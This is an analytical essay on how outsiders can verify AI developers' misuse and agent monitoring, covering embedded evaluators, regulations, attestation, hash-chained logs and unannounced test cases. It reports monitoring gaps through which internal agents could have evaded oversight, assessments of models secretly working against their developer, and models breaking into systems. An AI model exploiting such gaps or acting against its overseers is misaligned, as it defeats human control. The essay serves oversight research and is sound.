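### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in a developer's offices with access to its systems, documents and staff. Inspectors already do similar work in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Someone who tests a model only from outside can see whether it blocks a request, but not whether anybody read the flag that the request triggered.

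*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, flag harm reliably and pass flags to people who review them properly. The paper is about a company's own AI agents, but the same questions apply to monitoring customers. Most of the evidence so far is also about agents.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found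 ways agents could, in principle, have avoided monitoring.

Outsiders need the same kind of coverage estimate for customer traffic. The estimate for agent traffic means that between 6% and 25% of that traffic could have gone unmonitored, however good the monitor was. It describes the system in July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

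The public learned much less than OpenAI did. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether anything was missing.

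### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access." On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
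| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

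None of these assessments tests whether OpenAI catches customers who misuse its models. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but not on its scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes all four agreements but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Outsiders working on customer misuse have mostly attacked the safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company and government testers tried together to defeat its protections against biological misuse.

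The access is still considerable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it can include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data just because it makes the company look bad.

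Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors investigate, or set different terms for each assessor.

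OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That fairly describes a pilot, but Altman didn't mention a pilot with approved contacts when he made his promise.

For misuse monitoring, the restrictions would make it harder to check whether staff act on flags than to test the classifier that raises them. An evaluator can measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests without reading Slack messages. But a company is unlikely to describe a backlog of unread alerts in its official documents, while the people working through it will probably complain to each other. If the company also chooses which reviewers the evaluator meets, the evaluator may only hear from a team that is keeping up.

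Staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. He says Altman's promise now looks like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful around evaluators.

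### What evaluators can publish

Companies have had the right to approve some of what outside evaluators publish. In June, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. For its spring risk report, METR let each participating company decide which of that company's private information could appear.

Apollo's terms are better for readers than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm a relevant fact, though the public might still not learn what the employee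 said.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and the same access for outside assessors as for employees who do similar work. Serious concerns that the company doesn't resolve would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to government.

The evaluators also need enough people. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Customer traffic for a popular model would produce much more material, so evaluators would have to work from samples.

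Outside evaluators could save time by testing precise claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. An evaluator could disprove "A person reviews every severe flag within 24 hours" by finding one severe flag that went unreviewed for three days, whereas "We monitor for misuse" is too vague to disprove.

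### Anthropic, Accenture and who pays

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will have access comparable to an employee's and will test the model's safeguards, so its work could cover misuse monitoring. It also says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, a check that thezvi found missing from OpenAI's agreements. Neither Accenture nor OpenAI's four assessors seem to have published findings on customer misuse yet.

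The main worry about Accenture is its financial ties to Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. They were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* singles out this relationship as deserving attention.

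On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't meet that condition. Its staff could please Anthropic without lying, by choosing easy tests or describing a serious weakness as something to improve.

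Anthropic says that, in the long term, money for outside evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and others have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. In a field this small, almost every qualified evaluator will have some connection to a developer, so using several evaluators with different connections seems more realistic than looking for one with no connections. Anthropic's deal with Accenture allows this because it isn't exclusive, and Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

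### The White House accord

OpenAI says its November agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent assessment of safety controls. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump published it on 29 September with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

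The companies met officials on 3 December and set target dates. By 31 December 2026, each is supposed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance with the accord.

According to Reuters, the controls the White House describes are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but an auditor could check all of them without looking at whether the company catches criminals among its customers. A board committee would also be assessing its own company, and the deadlines are voluntary commitments, so missing one would not break the law.

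### What the laws require

Several laws now require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) give the main dates for the American laws.

| Rules | What developers must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No independent verification |
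| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No independent verification |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework that covers how outsiders assess risks and safeguards | An independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life | Qualified independent evaluators for model evaluations |

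New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Incident reports help officials respond, but, like threat reports, they leave out whatever the developer missed. Suppose two companies each have ten serious cases of misuse in a year. One detects nine and reports them all, while the other detects two and reports both. The second company has much worse monitoring, but it would look safer to anyone who only counted reports. A regulator could correct for this by checking the reports against attacks that outsiders discover.

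The Illinois audit could be more useful because someone outside the company has to conduct it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, including its requirements for the company's published framework. If a company promises in its framework to test a classifier every quarter, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place, even if the classifier failed half of them. The audit will be strongest where the company has promised something measurable, such as a maximum time for reviewing severe flags.

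Developers influence how strict their own audits are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU code, sets out how the company assesses and reduces risks in areas including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The EU code also lets companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A regulator could reduce this influence by requiring every framework to state what share of traffic the company monitors, how often its classifiers miss known misuse and how long flags wait for review.

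Whistleblowers can help outsiders check a developer's claim that its staff act on flags, because an employee may know that a team closes alerts without reading them. California's law protects some employees who report problems. In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compared that law with New York's and found no such protection in New York's.

### How remote attestation works

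Technical proof can partly replace trust in a company's word. Remote attestation is cryptographic evidence that a distant computer is running a particular, unaltered program. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't tamper with it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users check whether a safety filter handled their conversation. It works roughly as follows:

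1. The developer publishes the filter's code, so that anyone can compute its hash.
2. The developer loads the filter into the protected environment, which computes the hash of the program it has actually loaded.
3. A user sends a request. The filter screens the exchange, and the user gets an answer.
4. The environment signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and answer. The developer doesn't have the signing key.
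5. The user checks the signature and compares both hashes with the expected ones.

If the developer had secretly changed one line of the filter, the program's hash would be wrong, and swapping in a different answer would make the other hash wrong. Jin and colleagues simulated both kinds of cheating and also tampered with the signed statement, and the checks detected every attempt.

Running the system in the protected environment increased delays by 34% on average. The server cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but this was still only 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent. These figures come from a small chatbot that sent its requests to models running elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of the delays and costs of protecting a leading model.

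The main limitation of attestation is that it shows only that a program ran, not how well it detects unsafe material. The content filter in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of the material it flagged as unsafe was harmless. A user could still get a valid proof for each piece of unsafe material it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise attestation as proof of safety.

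Publishing the code also helps attackers, who can study the filter and practise against it. A developer could instead show a secret classifier to an auditor, who would publish only its hash. Users would have to trust the auditor's judgement of the classifier, but they could still check that the developer was running the version the auditor had seen.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes a way to prove how a model scored on a test. The auditor loads the test and the developer loads the model into a protected environment, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The environment runs the test and signs the result. The auditor and developer then publish the result in a public registry, where users can confirm that they are talking to the model that passed. If the test covered misuse, the result would provide some evidence that monitoring detects it, but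 a signed result from an easy test would still be weak evidence.

Attestation also has a weakness specific to misuse. Honest users may check that a monitor handled their requests, but attackers have no reason to complain if it didn't handle theirs. A company could send valid proofs to every customer who asks and still leave a large part of its traffic unmonitored. To show full coverage, it would have to make the model unable to run without the monitor and convince an auditor that it isn't running another copy elsewhere.

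Updates are another challenge for such designs, as Tetali notes. Any change to a classifier changes its hash. When Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of launch, an auditor would have had to examine the new version before anyone could rely on its hash. A slow audit could delay an urgent fix, but if companies could update first and explain later, the proof would mean very little in the meantime.

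### Logs and keys

Outsiders can use a tamper-proof log to check what a company did with flags and records. In a simple version, the system computes a hash of the first entry, then a hash of the second entry together with the first hash, and so on, so each hash depends on everything before it. The company sends the latest hash to an outsider every day. If somebody later deletes entry 500 out of 10,000, every hash from that point on changes, and the log no longer matches the hashes the outsider has.

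If a company logs when each flag arrived and what happened to it, an auditor could check whether staff act on flags by picking 100 at random and asking to see the case files. If staff had handled all 100 properly, the auditor could be 95% confident that they mishandle less than about 3% of logged flags. This check would miss flags that the company never logged, so the auditor would also need to see how log entries are created.

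The same method can help customers check that staff read their records only for safety reasons. Each time a staff member opens a conversation, the log should contain a matching flag. Any access without a matching flag would need an explanation.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the provider can't normally see customers' data. Before sending anything to the provider, the system has to declare it in a ledger that the user can read. In a test, the contents of the outgoing messages matched the declarations, and the user and the provider could retrieve the same investigation report and the same reason for disclosing it. The system also checks that its hardware is in a secure mode before the model starts.

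In that test, the AI model left the user's secret out of the report, but no separate program would have removed it. If the model had included the secret, the ledger would have shown the user the leak but not prevented it. The ledger also can't record whether an employee who reads a report remembers a business plan or writes it down.

Customer-held keys give the customer some control before anything leaks. The company encrypts its stored records, and the customer keeps the key needed to read them. If the key service logs each use, the customer can see when software has opened the records and refuse further requests. With attestation, the customer could release the key only to a computer that proves it is running the agreed monitoring program.

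OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both use customer-held keys. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that OpenAI promised in August that its staff wouldn't be able to review such customers' content. Keys and attestation could let customers check much of that promise. But OpenAI still receives alerts, and cryptography can't show whether it uses them only to prevent harm or also to price a customer's next contract.

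### Unannounced test cases

An auditor can measure how much misuse the monitoring misses by running the blind test cases described earlier and counting how many the company catches. None of the technical methods above measures this. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among the options for embedded evaluators.

Suppose the company misses a fraction *m* of such cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is:

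(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A company that misses 1% of cases would catch all 300 test cases only about 4.9% of the time. If it catches all 300, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. If it catches all of *n* test cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Test cases, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
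| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A few misses raise the limit noticeably. The upper limit is about 1.6% if the company catches 299 of the 300 and about 2.6% if it catches 297.

The result applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If 280 of the 300 cases were about ransomware and 20 were about biological weapons, catching all 20 would show only that the miss rate for biological weapons cases is probably below 14%. An auditor who wants to show that the miss rate is probably below 1% for both kinds needs about 300 cases of each.

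The cases also have to differ substantially from one another. An auditor might write ten harmful requests and make 30 small variations of each. If a classifier that catches one version nearly always catches the rest, the test contains only about ten independent cases, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%.

Long campaigns are the most expensive to imitate. If each one takes 20 requests over a month from its own account, 300 campaigns would need 300 accounts and 6,000 requests. For models restricted to verified users, the auditor would also need convincing fake companies and job histories. Auditors may be able to afford only 30 campaigns, which would leave the limit at 9.5%. The public would still know more than it does now about how often developers miss organised attackers.

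The monitoring staff shouldn't recognise the test accounts, but a few people have to know about the test, because otherwise the company might report an invented attacker to the police. The auditor could give a sealed list of the accounts to a third party who can step in to prevent this. Publishing a hash of the list before the test would also stop the auditor from quietly dropping inconvenient cases afterwards.

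A government laboratory or another vetted organisation should run the biology tests and keep the answers, since some may be dangerous. To test monitoring for most cybercrime, an auditor can aim requests at invented companies on isolated computers.

Test cases are much less useful for checking that a company uses monitoring records only for monitoring. An auditor could put a distinctive made-up fact in a prompt and later ask a newer model about it. If the model knew the fact, the company had probably trained on the record, but if the model didn't know it, the company might still have used the record in some other way.

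When the company misses a case, the result doesn't show why. The traffic may have bypassed the monitor, the classifier may have labeled it harmless, or a reviewer may have closed the alert by mistake. An evaluator inside the company could find out by following the request through the logs, so a company that hosts embedded evaluators would learn more from these tests than one that receives only a score.
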